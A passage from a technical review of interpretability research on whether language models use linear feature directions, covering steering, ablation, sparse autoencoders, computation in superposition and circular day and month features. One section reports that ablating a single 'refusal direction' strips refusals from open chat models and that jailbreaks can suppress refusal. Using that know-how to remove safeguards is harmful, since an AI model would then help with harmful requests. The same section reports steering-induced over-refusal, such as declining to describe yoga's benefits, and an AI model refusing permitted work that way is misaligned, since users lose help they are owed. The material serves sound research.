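Replacing the whole activation with one from French text gives (1, 0), and the output stays the same. If swapping one direction has an effect that swapping the entire activation does not, the swap has probably triggered something the network does not normally do. Finding directions by averaging ordinary activations also helps. The difference between the average French activation and the average of the others is (1, 0), which fails every test, as it should. A method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect on the output would tend to pick out the second entry.

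Lee and colleagues describe Park and others' causal version of the linear representation hypothesis, which distinguishes measuring a concept with a linear probe from modifying it by adding a vector. Someone could do both without showing that the network connects the two.

### Steering and ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known demonstrations come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. For the latents they studied most closely, they asked whether the concept was reliably present when the latent was active, and whether changing the latent had a matching effect on behaviour. These are some of the effects that *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports, with strengths relative to each latent's observed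 maximum:

| Latent | Clamped to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | The model identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 times | It mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Error in code | 3 times | It reports an error in correct code |
| Error in code | −5 times | It gives the output that faulty code would have had without the bug |
| Function that adds | 5 times | It says that a function that multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3 |

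Templeton and colleagues had interpreted the bridge and transit latents only from the texts that activated them, and they steered in contexts where these latents were inactive, so their interpretations correctly predicted the effects. The addition result is especially hard to attribute to a general disturbance, because the model also wrongly said that the function returned a sum. But no text activates these latents at three or ten times their maximum, and a latent that passes through a ReLU is never negative. The results show that later layers can respond to these directions in the expected way, though they are weaker evidence that later layers do so at ordinary strengths.

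The ablation experiments bear on this more directly, because they start from the strength a latent has on a given text and set it to zero. In one experiment, the model was prompted for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose removal most reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the model was prompted for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered most, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. If removing a latent merely disturbed the network, there would be no reason for its effect to depend on the question.

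A latent's activation was a poor guide to how much the network used it. The California latent was the 97th most active on the first prompt, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents mainly reflected the input or the output and did not show any intermediate steps.

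### Refusal

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction behind this behaviour in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation instructions while changing other behaviour least.

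Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

This design avoids several of the problems above. The direction is the difference between two averages of ordinary activations, and adding it moves a harmless activation by about that difference, so the result stays near the normal range. Adding and removing the direction also have opposite effects in all 13 models. This is probably the strongest evidence that a language model uses a particular direction.

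Controlling refusal with a direction does not show that later layers read a variable that means "refuse". Harmful and harmless requests differ in more than the response they call for, and the difference between their average activations mixes all of these differences. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two later results. Zhao and others extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal from different token positions, and interventions suggested that the two work separately. A jailbreak could suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal remained. Wollschläger and others found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal.

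*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals based on safety policy, the model's limited abilities and vague requests. The directions differed geometrically, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that the kinds of refusal share a core set of latents, and that other latents shape the style of each kind.

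Part of this pattern would appear even if later layers read refusal in only one way. A neuron with input weights v responds to a push along any direction whose dot product with v is positive, which includes half of all directions, though it responds only weakly to most of them. So finding many directions that steer refusal does not show that the network reads many. Ablation distinguishes the cases better, and the same study found that several components of refusal remained after it. The network seems to use the direction found by Arditi and colleagues, but that direction is not the only cause of refusals.

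### Sparse feature circuits

Steering one latent shows little about what else the network needs to produce a behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to find all the latents that matter for a task by patching between pairs of ordinary sentences. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 latents per dimension. For example, they paired the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured the model's log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent's importance is the change in this difference when the model runs on the first input but the latent is set to the strength it has on the second.

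Running the model once per latent would take too long. They estimated the effects from gradients instead, which say how fast the output changes as a latent's strength changes, averaged over ten points between the two strengths. They kept the latents with large estimated effects as the "circuit" and set everything else to its average value. The share of the model's performance that survives is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

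where m is the average score with only the circuit C intact, with everything set to its average (∅), or with the full model M. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 components recovered most of the performance. Getting half of it from individual neurons took about 1,500. Removing only a few of the circuit's components destroyed the model's ability to do the task, whereas hundreds of neurons had to go for the same effect.

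The comparison makes the latents look somewhat better than they are, because the components included the reconstruction errors. These errors are the 1 to 15% of the variance that the autoencoders missed, and each one is a whole vector instead of a single direction. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. This does not affect the second finding, since the small removals had their effect even with all the errors left in place.

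Marks and colleagues also inspected one small circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. Some of its latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, some marked where the intervening clause began, and others favoured singular or plural verbs. This is close to the use claim, that one part of the network sets a direction and later parts act on it. But the circuit had 86 components and a faithfulness of 0.21, so this account covers only about a fifth of the performance.

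They then used removal to make a prediction about new inputs. They trained a profession classifier on top of Pythia, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, the classifier identified profession correctly 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. A person then read the descriptions of the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%. Accuracy on the worst group, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The edit worked as the descriptions predicted, and it set sparse latents to zero, a value they often have anyway. But the added classifier accounted for some of the use of these latents, so this is less direct evidence about Pythia's own layers. The same approach led to attribution graphs, which trace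 effects of this kind through every layer of larger models.

### Concepts that steer unreliably

Steering can work on average and still fail in many cases. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's persona or attitudes, with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). For each dataset, they took the average difference between the activations for the two answers and added it to the model's activations with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line to show how the model's preference for the target answer changed with the multiplier. A positive slope means that steering worked, and a negative slope means that it pushed the model away from the target answer.

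The slopes varied widely between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, steering pushed the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these when computing the vectors. Steering hardly affected some behaviours. The vectors usually still worked when the instructions in the prompt changed, but less well on average.

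These pushes were no larger than 1.5 times the average difference between ordinary activations, so excessive strength is an unlikely explanation. Tan and colleagues suggest that the unsteerable behaviours may not have linear representations, that each may be several behaviours under one name, or that the datasets were too small or too poor. Only the first possibility would count against directions in general. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supports a more specific explanation, since steering worked better when the differences for individual pairs pointed in a similar direction to their average and when the activations for the two answers formed well-separated clusters.

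When the differences point in different directions, their average represents none of them well. If 400 differences of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a cosine of about 1/√400, or 0.05, with each one. Steering along it would fail whether or not the network used a direction for each question. Unreliable steering therefore refutes the claim that the network uses this particular vector for this behaviour on all these inputs, but the network may still use some other direction.

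### Latents against simple baselines

*AxBench* tested steering in two layers of each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own latents, which should have favoured the autoencoders. For each concept, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method steered it towards the concept. Another model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so steering strongly enough to make the text incoherent scored zero.

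Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with autoencoder latents did worse than adding the difference between average activations. Prompting changes the whole activation in ways the model learned in training, so its advantage is weak evidence about whether the network uses any one direction. The comparison between latents and differences of averages matters more because both methods push the activation along a single line. It suggests that the typical latent is not the best direction for the concept in its label.

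Steering with a latent may also fail because the latent's label is wrong. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores, both based on the tokens its direction would promote if multiplied directly by the network's final matrix. The input score measures whether the latent is active on those tokens, and the output score measures whether pushing along the latent makes the model produce them. Latents with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. The study covered only single latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 models.

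People usually label latents from the texts that activate them, which is evidence about what activates a latent, not about what it does. A latent that responds to baseball could feed into a calculation about the topic without making the model say "baseball". It would then fail a steering benchmark even though the network used it. A high output score doesn't establish use either, as the "baguette" vector shows.

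In their reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen brought steering with latents close to the performance of the fine-tuning method LoRA, though prompting still did better. They matched latents in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, discarded latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. Because they selected latents partly for their ability to steer, the result shows that some latents in the dictionary steer well, but not that most do.

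*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing latents by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resembled the direction of a probe for the behaviour had similar effects to one another, and the paper suggests steering with them together. If a dictionary splits one feature into several latents, the effect of steering with only one of them understates how much the network uses the feature.

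### What the weights of later layers add

Every test so far changes an activation and measures the effect. The weights provide evidence without such an intervention. A neuron with input weights v computes v·h from the activation h, and a feature stored along g with strength f contributes f(v·g) to the result. If the cosine between v and g is near what chance would give, about 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions, the feature barely affects the neuron. A cosine of 0.3 would be about 14 times larger. Multiplying v·g by the feature's typical strength then shows how much the feature contributes to the neuron's input on real text.

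In the two-entry example, the network stores French along (1, 0), while the later layers' weights point along the second entry, v = (0, 1). The dot product of these directions is zero, so the later layers don't use the French feature. But the dot product of v with the misleading direction w is 0.71, so checking the weights against w alone would wrongly suggest that they do. The check has to use the direction in which the network writes the feature, which can differ from the direction a probe finds.

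Evidence from weights has limits. A neuron may read a direction strongly and still stay off because of its offset or its other inputs. Intermediate layers can also transform a feature before anything reads it, in which case the original direction no longer appears in the weights. And in a layer with many overlapping directions, every neuron's weights overlap slightly with all of them. Weights are most useful together with an intervention. If they identify a few neurons that read the French direction, then removing that direction while holding those neurons at their original values should cancel most of the effect of the removal. Shi and colleagues similarly require an effect to travel through the pathway that the claim names.

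### What would refute the use claim

One could test the claim that Gemma 2 2B uses a given direction for French at the output of its twelfth layer by swapping the values along this direction between French and other texts, on a large and varied collection, and recording the changes in later layers and in the final output. One would also move the same activations by the same amounts along many random directions. The claim would be false if the French direction had no more effect than the random ones, while swapping the entire activation did have an effect.

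The claim could still be true in two ways. Another component might compensate for the change, which researchers could check by looking for a second copy of the feature and swapping both. Or the network might use the French feature only for something the collection didn't include, such as answering questions about which language a text is in. Because nobody can rule out an arbitrarily small effect on some unseen text, researchers have to state in advance which behaviours count and how large an effect would matter.

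Confirming many features one at a time does not show that the network uses all of them. Researchers mostly test latents they can describe and that seem likely to have a visible effect. A random sample would be more informative. If 300 latents drawn at random all passed, one could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dictionary would fail. Even that result would not cover features missing from the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

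Confirmed latents also do not correspond one to one with the features the network uses. In Smith's nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes, for example, removing the "red circle" latent on a red circle would remove both red and circle, and pushing along it would add both, so all nine latents could pass the tests. A researcher would count nine confirmed features in six dimensions and conclude that the network uses features in superposition, although it uses only six features, all at right angles.

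## Whether networks compute on shared neurons

A network can store features and read them back using only linear operations. But computing a new feature from old ones usually takes a nonlinear step, and a layer performs only one such step per neuron. According to the computation claim, a layer can still compute more new features than it has neurons.

### One neuron for one condition

Suppose that x and y are each 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and that the network needs the feature "x and y", such as "French and legal". No weighted sum of x and y equals it, even with an offset. The values of such a sum at (0, 0) and (1, 1) always add up to the same total as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but for "x and y" the two totals are 1 and 0. A single neuron can do it:

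ReLU(x + y − 1)

This is 0 when at most one feature is present and 1 when both are.

A linear classifier can detect the combination without any such neuron, because x + y exceeds 1.5 only when both features are present. So if a probe with a threshold finds "French legal prose" in an activation, the network may have stored only "French" and "legal". A test for computation has to require the readout to produce the value of the combination, or use a combination such as "exactly one of the two", which no threshold on a weighted sum of x and y can detect.

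If a layer uses one neuron per condition, the number of neurons it needs grows quickly. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so computing one condition for each pair would take 499,500 neurons.

### Sharing neurons between conditions

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that a much smaller layer can do the same job if few features are present at once. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random selection of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active whenever at least two of its selected features are present. To read "x and y", one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose selections include both.

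Some illustrative numbers show how the errors stay small. Take 1,000 features and 20,000 neurons, and let each neuron include each feature with probability 0.05. A neuron then has about 50 features in its selection, and any two features share about 50 neurons. Suppose that three features are present:

- If x and y are both present, every shared neuron outputs 1, or 2 if its selection also includes the third feature. The reading is about 1.05.
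- If x is present without y, a shared neuron is active only if its selection includes one of the other two features. The reading is about 0.10, give or take 0.04.
- If neither is present, a shared neuron is active only if it includes at least two of the three. The reading is below 0.01.

A threshold of ½ gives the right answer for nearly every pair, with 25 times fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron takes part in over a thousand conditions, so its output alone is weak evidence about any one of them. But the other conditions that activate it differ from neuron to neuron, so averaging across neurons reduces their effect.

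The construction depends heavily on few features being present at once. With eleven present, the false reading for a pair with only one member present would average 0.5. With four times as many neurons, one can halve the probability of including each feature, which halves the errors while two features still share about 50 neurons.

If the number of features present at once stays fixed, the number of neurons has to grow only as a power of log d, where d is the total number of features. This result is asymptotic, and Shi and colleagues point out that the power is the eighth. For a million features, log₂⁸ d is about 25 billion, which is fewer than the 500 billion pairs but far more neurons than any layer has. The proof is more demanding than the example above because it covers every pair and every allowed combination of features.

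If the input features themselves overlap, each neuron also picks up interference from every feature in its selection, whether or not that feature is present. A rough estimate for random directions is that the number of neurons must then grow as d^(2/3), where d is the number of input features. The paper's abstract gives this figure, but in its theorem for overlapping inputs the number of neurons grows only as √d. For a million features, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, so either way the layer would have fewer neurons than input features, let alone pairs of features.

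### Errors that carry over to the next layer

A reading of 0.10 instead of 0 does little harm once, but a deep network would feed it into the next set of conditions, where the errors could grow. The obvious remedy is to round each reading. Two neurons can do this for one feature with reading r:

2 ReLU(r − ¼) − 2 ReLU(r − ¾)

This gives 0 for any reading below ¼ and 1 for any reading above ¾. If every feature had its own pair of neurons, the features would no longer share neurons, so Hänni and colleagues apply the rounding to neurons that each carry a random mixture of features. They alternate these "error correction" layers with layers that compute conditions. On all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs, a network of width m can then imitate a logical circuit about m^1.5 wide, whose depth can grow as any power of its width. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result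 is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

Hänni and colleagues also require each reading to be close to 0 or 1, not merely on the correct side of a threshold. They argue for this using two features, one present when x > 0 and the other when y > 0, for numbers x and y between −1 and 1. According to them, no single layer can make "x > 0 and y > 0" detectable by a threshold on a weighted sum of its outputs. This example seems to be wrong, because three neurons are enough:

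ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y)

This equals the smaller of x and y, which is positive exactly when both are. The requirement still makes sense for networks in superposition. If x is 0.001, interference of 0.01 can change the answer, and later rounding cannot recover the correct one.

### How many neurons a family of conditions needs

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the size of networks that compute on shared neurons. Storing d′ sparse yes-or-no features takes only on the order of log d′ dimensions, but a network needs at least on the order of √(d′ log d′) neurons to be able to compute, with suitable weights, any list of d′ conditions like "x and y".

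The proof counts the orders in which the conditions can appear among the outputs. For a million conditions there are 1,000,000! orders. Each order is a different function, so the weights must be able to take at least that many settings, which requires about 18.5 million bits. A single layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights. At one bit per weight, m must therefore be at least 4,300, close to the 4,500 that √(d′ log₂ d′) gives. The bound depends heavily on the number of layers and the bits per weight. With ten such layers and eight bits per weight, the same argument requires only about 480 neurons per layer. Storage alone needs fewer neurons because a list of the present features is short, whereas the weights have to specify what to compute from them.

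The argument does not depend on the activation function or on how the network works, but it has several assumptions:

- It covers a family of functions, and a network built for one particular function could be much smaller.
- The order of the outputs matters. If the network only has to produce the right set of outputs, the bound is weaker.
- Converting bits to neurons assumes square layers, a fixed number of them, and a fixed number of bits per weight.
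- The network may make mistakes on a fixed share of the test inputs, up to half, but each of these inputs turns on exactly the two features of one listed condition.

The second assumption may not suit trained networks. Their later layers can adapt to whatever order training produces, so the weaker bound probably fits these networks better. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their results may overstate the limits on tasks where order doesn't matter.

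Because of the first assumption, the bound doesn't contradict the construction of Hänni and colleagues. About 1,415 features form a million pairs, and a layer that makes all of them available computes a single fixed function, so its weights don't have to specify a choice among pairs. The readout weights specify that choice, and they don't count towards the layer's width. For example, a later layer that needs a particular thousand of the pairs has to select them with its own weights.

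Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to their bound. For most conditions, they assign the output its own random set of neurons and connect both inputs to that set. Each neuron in the set computes ReLU(x + y − 1), and the next layer averages over the set and suppresses the noise from overlapping sets. If an input feature appears in more than about d′^(1/4) conditions (32 when d′ is a million), its many sets would interfere too much. They instead give each of these features its own code, which is closer to the approach of Hänni and colleagues.

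These are the approximate widths for a million outputs, with constants ignored and logarithms to base 2:

| Task | Width | For a million |
|---|---|---|
| Store the features | log d′ | 20 |
| Compute any ordered list, necessary | √(d′ log d′) | 4,500 |
| Compute any ordered list, sufficient with two features present | √d′ log d′ | 20,000 |
| Compute with one neuron per condition | d′ | 1,000,000 |

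The third row applies when at most two input features are present. With v features present, the number of neurons needed rises by a factor of about v2ᵛ log d. With ten features present out of a million, that factor is about 200,000, and using one neuron per condition would take far fewer neurons. So these results don't determine how many features a layer of a language model could compute on ordinary text.

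### Random layers already contain the answers

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover every "x and y" from a layer's outputs even if the layer's input weights are random, as long as it has enough neurons.

Let u and v be a neuron's random weights for x and y. The readout adds the neuron's output if u and v have the same sign and subtracts it if they have opposite signs. When only x is present, the output doesn't depend on v, so the additions and subtractions cancel on average. When both are present, neurons with weights of the same sign respond more strongly, because opposite weights partly cancel. For normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 0.80 for neurons with same-sign weights and 0.33 for those with opposite-sign weights. The total is therefore positive and can be scaled to 1. If no other features are present, the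 typical error with m neurons is about 3/√m to 4/√m, or 0.03 to 0.04 with 10,000 neurons.

A random layer therefore passes the readout test for computing a feature such as "French legal prose", and does so for every pair of features at once, on neurons that all the pairs share. But its weights contain nothing learned, and no later layer uses any of the combinations. The result may also explain why linear probes can find "exactly one of the two" for arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models, an observation that Hänni and colleagues cite. "Exactly one of x and y" equals x + y − 2(x and y), so it becomes readable as soon as "x and y" does.

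Hänni and colleagues take this as a reason to be cautious about treating probes and sparse-autoencoder latents as evidence that a network uses the features they find. More hopefully, they also conclude that real networks may well use something like their construction, since training starts from weights that already provide it. Both conclusions seem reasonable, because the proof makes it more likely that training could find shared computation but greatly weakens the usual evidence that it has.

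### Networks that learned to share neurons

Small trained networks provide better evidence, because researchers can inspect all their weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on logical formulas. One network had 16 yes-or-no inputs, 16 neurons and one output, and was trained to indicate whether at least one of eight conditions held. Each condition was an "and" of two inputs, and each input belonged to exactly one condition.

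The trained weights resembled the output codes of Adler and Shavit's construction. The two inputs of each condition had nearly identical weights on the neurons that push the output towards "true". Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights on the same six neurons. One of these, neuron 4, served four of the eight conditions. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different conditions, and their codes share only two neurons, so turning on both gives a much weaker signal than turning on 3 and 11. Other neurons push the output towards "false" when an input is present without its partner, which cancels some of the remaining error.

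This network could have computed its eight conditions without sharing neurons, since it had 16 neurons and each condition needed only one. Adler and colleagues suggest that there are many more ways to solve the task with overlapping codes than with separate neurons, so training is more likely to reach one of them. The example therefore shows that a network can learn to compute on polysemantic neurons, but not that it can compute more features than it has neurons.

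Adler and colleagues then trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons to detect increasing numbers of conditions, each an "and" of four inputs. For all three sizes, training error began to appear when the number of conditions reached the number of neurons. They take this as evidence that the codes had run out of room. But a network with one neuron per condition would also begin to fail at that point, so the result is little evidence that sharing neurons let these networks handle more conditions than they had neurons. Each network also had a single output, so it never had to make the conditions separately readable.

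*Compressed Computation* (2025) trained small networks on the all-pairs task and found dense circuits. The networks did not approach the theoretical limits, which the paper attributes to a design that restricted the number of neurons but allowed many parameters.

### The dispute over compressed computation

The clearest attempt to train a network to compute more functions than it has neurons began with a model by Dan Braun and colleagues in 2025. The model had 50 neurons and 100 inputs, few of which were nonzero at once. For each input xᵢ, it had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), with a direct connection around the neurons supplying the xᵢ term. A network that computed 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average error of 0.083 per input, counting only cases where that input is nonzero. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing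 more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the direct connection. The model first placed its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and these directions overlapped slightly. The direct connection therefore leaked a little of each input into the other outputs. Training the neurons in this model is equivalent to training them to produce

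y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M records the leaks. The neurons could lower the error by fitting Mx, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with leaks also fell back to the baseline as soon as they continued training it without leaks. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point, and the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 strongest directions of M. A solution they built by hand from M alone beat the baseline but not the trained network, so they could not fully explain the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The control with M = 0 is still strong evidence against the original interpretation, since a network computing 100 ReLUs should do well when it has nothing else to compute.

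Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then obtained shared computation on the same task by changing the training objective. They removed the direct connection and confirmed that a network trained on squared error still learned half the features and ignored the others. When they trained on the fourth power of the error instead, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Heimersheim is an author of all three studies, so this is largely one group correcting its own work.

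The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones than squared error does. With squared error, one error of 0.5 adds as much to the loss as 25 errors of 0.1. With the fourth power, it adds 25 times as much as all of them together. Ignoring a feature produces a few large errors, while sharing neurons spreads small errors over many features, so the fourth power favours sharing. The other exponents tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

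They worked out most of how the network computes on shared neurons. Each feature has a code, which is a set of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and its input weights to those neurons average 0.34. Its weights to the other neurons are slightly negative, about −0.02, so when only that feature has a positive input, only the neurons in its code activate. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. To test whether the codes determine the output, they moved the activity that one feature produced on its neurons onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature.

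Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also replaced all the input weights with two values, one for neurons in a feature's code and one for the rest, and computed the output weights from these with a single scaling factor. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while the solution that ignores half the features has a loss 28 times as high. A hand-designed code with five neurons per feature and small overlaps did about as well as the two-value weights. They could not fully explain why the trained network remained slightly better than either.

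This is good evidence that training can find computation on shared neurons. But the network computes only two functions per neuron, and each function depends on a single input, so it never combines features as "x and y" does. Its outputs are also systematically too small, at about 0.81 of the correct value for a single active input, which limits how much each feature interferes with the others. Language models train on neither of these losses, and the squared-error result shows that the same network can learn shared computation or none on the same task, depending on the loss.

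### Evidence from language models

No study appears to have shown a layer of a language model computing more features than it has neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported the closest evidence, which is that Pythia-1B represents compound words such as "social security", each a combination of features, without a single neuron for any of them. But these compounds occupy small sets of neurons, whereas Hänni and colleagues expect networks that rely heavily on superposition to spread their features more widely. The result on random layers also shows that finding such a compound on several neurons with a probe is weak evidence that training put it there.

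Other evidence is indirect. Computing on shared neurons over many layers should require error correction, so later layers should suppress small disturbances except those along feature directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by turning activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measuring the effect near the end of the network. Small disturbances had almost no effect. The paper recorded how far the activation had to turn before the effect passed a threshold, first for single directions and then for mixtures of two.

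An exponent summarizes the results. An exponent of 2 means that an even mixture of two directions needs as large a push as either direction alone, after adjusting for how sensitive the network is to each. Above 2, the mixture needs a larger push, so the network is especially sensitive to the pure directions. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for concepts such as gender, languages and verb tenses had an average exponent of 2.42 and a median of 2.30. The most active sparse-autoencoder latents averaged 2.28, while random directions and other controls averaged 2.03 to 2.05. The result for concept directions also held in five other models.

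The effect is small. At an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their directions only approximate the network's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, but it was between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features.

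They also give other possible explanations, such as the network pulling activations back towards the region where ordinary ones lie. An exponent above 2 also isn't enough to identify a feature, since their preliminary searches for directions with high exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The test used only 33 concept directions, so it can't show that the network favours more directions than it has dimensions. Even if the network does correct errors, it might do so to protect stored features rather than to compute new ones on shared neurons.

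*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that interference between features predicts when language models make mistakes combining concepts. This would be expected if models compute on overlapping features with imperfect error correction. It would also happen if each combination had its own neuron that read its inputs from overlapping directions, so the result doesn't distinguish shared neurons from separate ones.

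### What would refute the computation claim

Bhagat and colleagues refuted, or nearly refuted, one specific version of the claim by removing a part of the task that the network could exploit without sharing neurons. Doing the same for a language model is harder because nobody knows all the features that a layer computes. In a layer with 16,000 neurons, a direct demonstration would need more than 16,000 new features.

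A more practical test would use a small group of neurons. Suppose a researcher claims that 50 neurons together compute 100 combinations of features. The claim would be false if a readout could recover the combinations' values at least as well from the layer's input, or from a copy of the layer with random weights. It would also be false if changing the neurons in one combination's pattern had no corresponding effect on later layers, or if 50 or fewer of the combinations accounted for all the effects. The codeword swap in the network trained on the fourth power of the error is a model for the test that changes neurons.

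The claim should also specify what counts as an error. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a layer can have an average error rate below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs. A million features form 500 billion pairs, so a layer that got one pair wrong on every input would have an error rate of two in a trillion. A low average error can also come from the network ignoring rare features, as it did under squared error. A width far below the number of features is therefore compatible with several mechanisms and isn't enough to show that a network computes in superposition.

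The general claim that networks compute on shared neurons is much harder to refute than a claim about 50 neurons. If researchers examined groups of neurons in several models and every group had a neuron for each combination that later layers use, that would be strong evidence against the general claim. But the search would be biased toward this result, because combinations on single neurons are easier to find than those spread across many.

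## Whether every feature is a single direction

The format claim, that every feature a network uses is a single direction, is easier to challenge than the other claims because one exception would refute it. Showing an exception requires evidence that a feature has some other shape in activation space and that the network uses that shape. Researchers have found circles, spirals and more unusual shapes in several networks, but the evidence that the networks use them varies widely in strength.

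### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) begin by asking when a group of dimensions should count as one feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into features that vary independently or features that are never active together. Place names might occupy a plane whose coordinates are latitude and longitude, and if these vary independently, the plane holds two ordinary features. Breeds of dog might share a group of dimensions but never be active together, so they would also count as separate features. A value that moves continuously around a circle is irreducible, because its coordinates constrain each other (if the cosine is 1, the sine has to be 0).

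"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping the directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, rebuilding activations from one cluster at a time, and plotting the results. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Their clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000, respectively, on a score that combined two measures of irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

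They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, about as many as random guessing would (7 and 12). So although GPT-2 contains the circles, there is no sign that it uses them for this task.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that mapped the activation at the day's token onto a circle. They moved the point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points across the circle's plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

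This is good evidence that later layers read the day from a plane, so "day of the week" is not a single direction in these models. It is weaker evidence that they use a circle, since seven points arranged around a centre in any other way could pass the same tests. Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time.

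Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that suggestion, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so the model seems to represent the time of day elsewhere.

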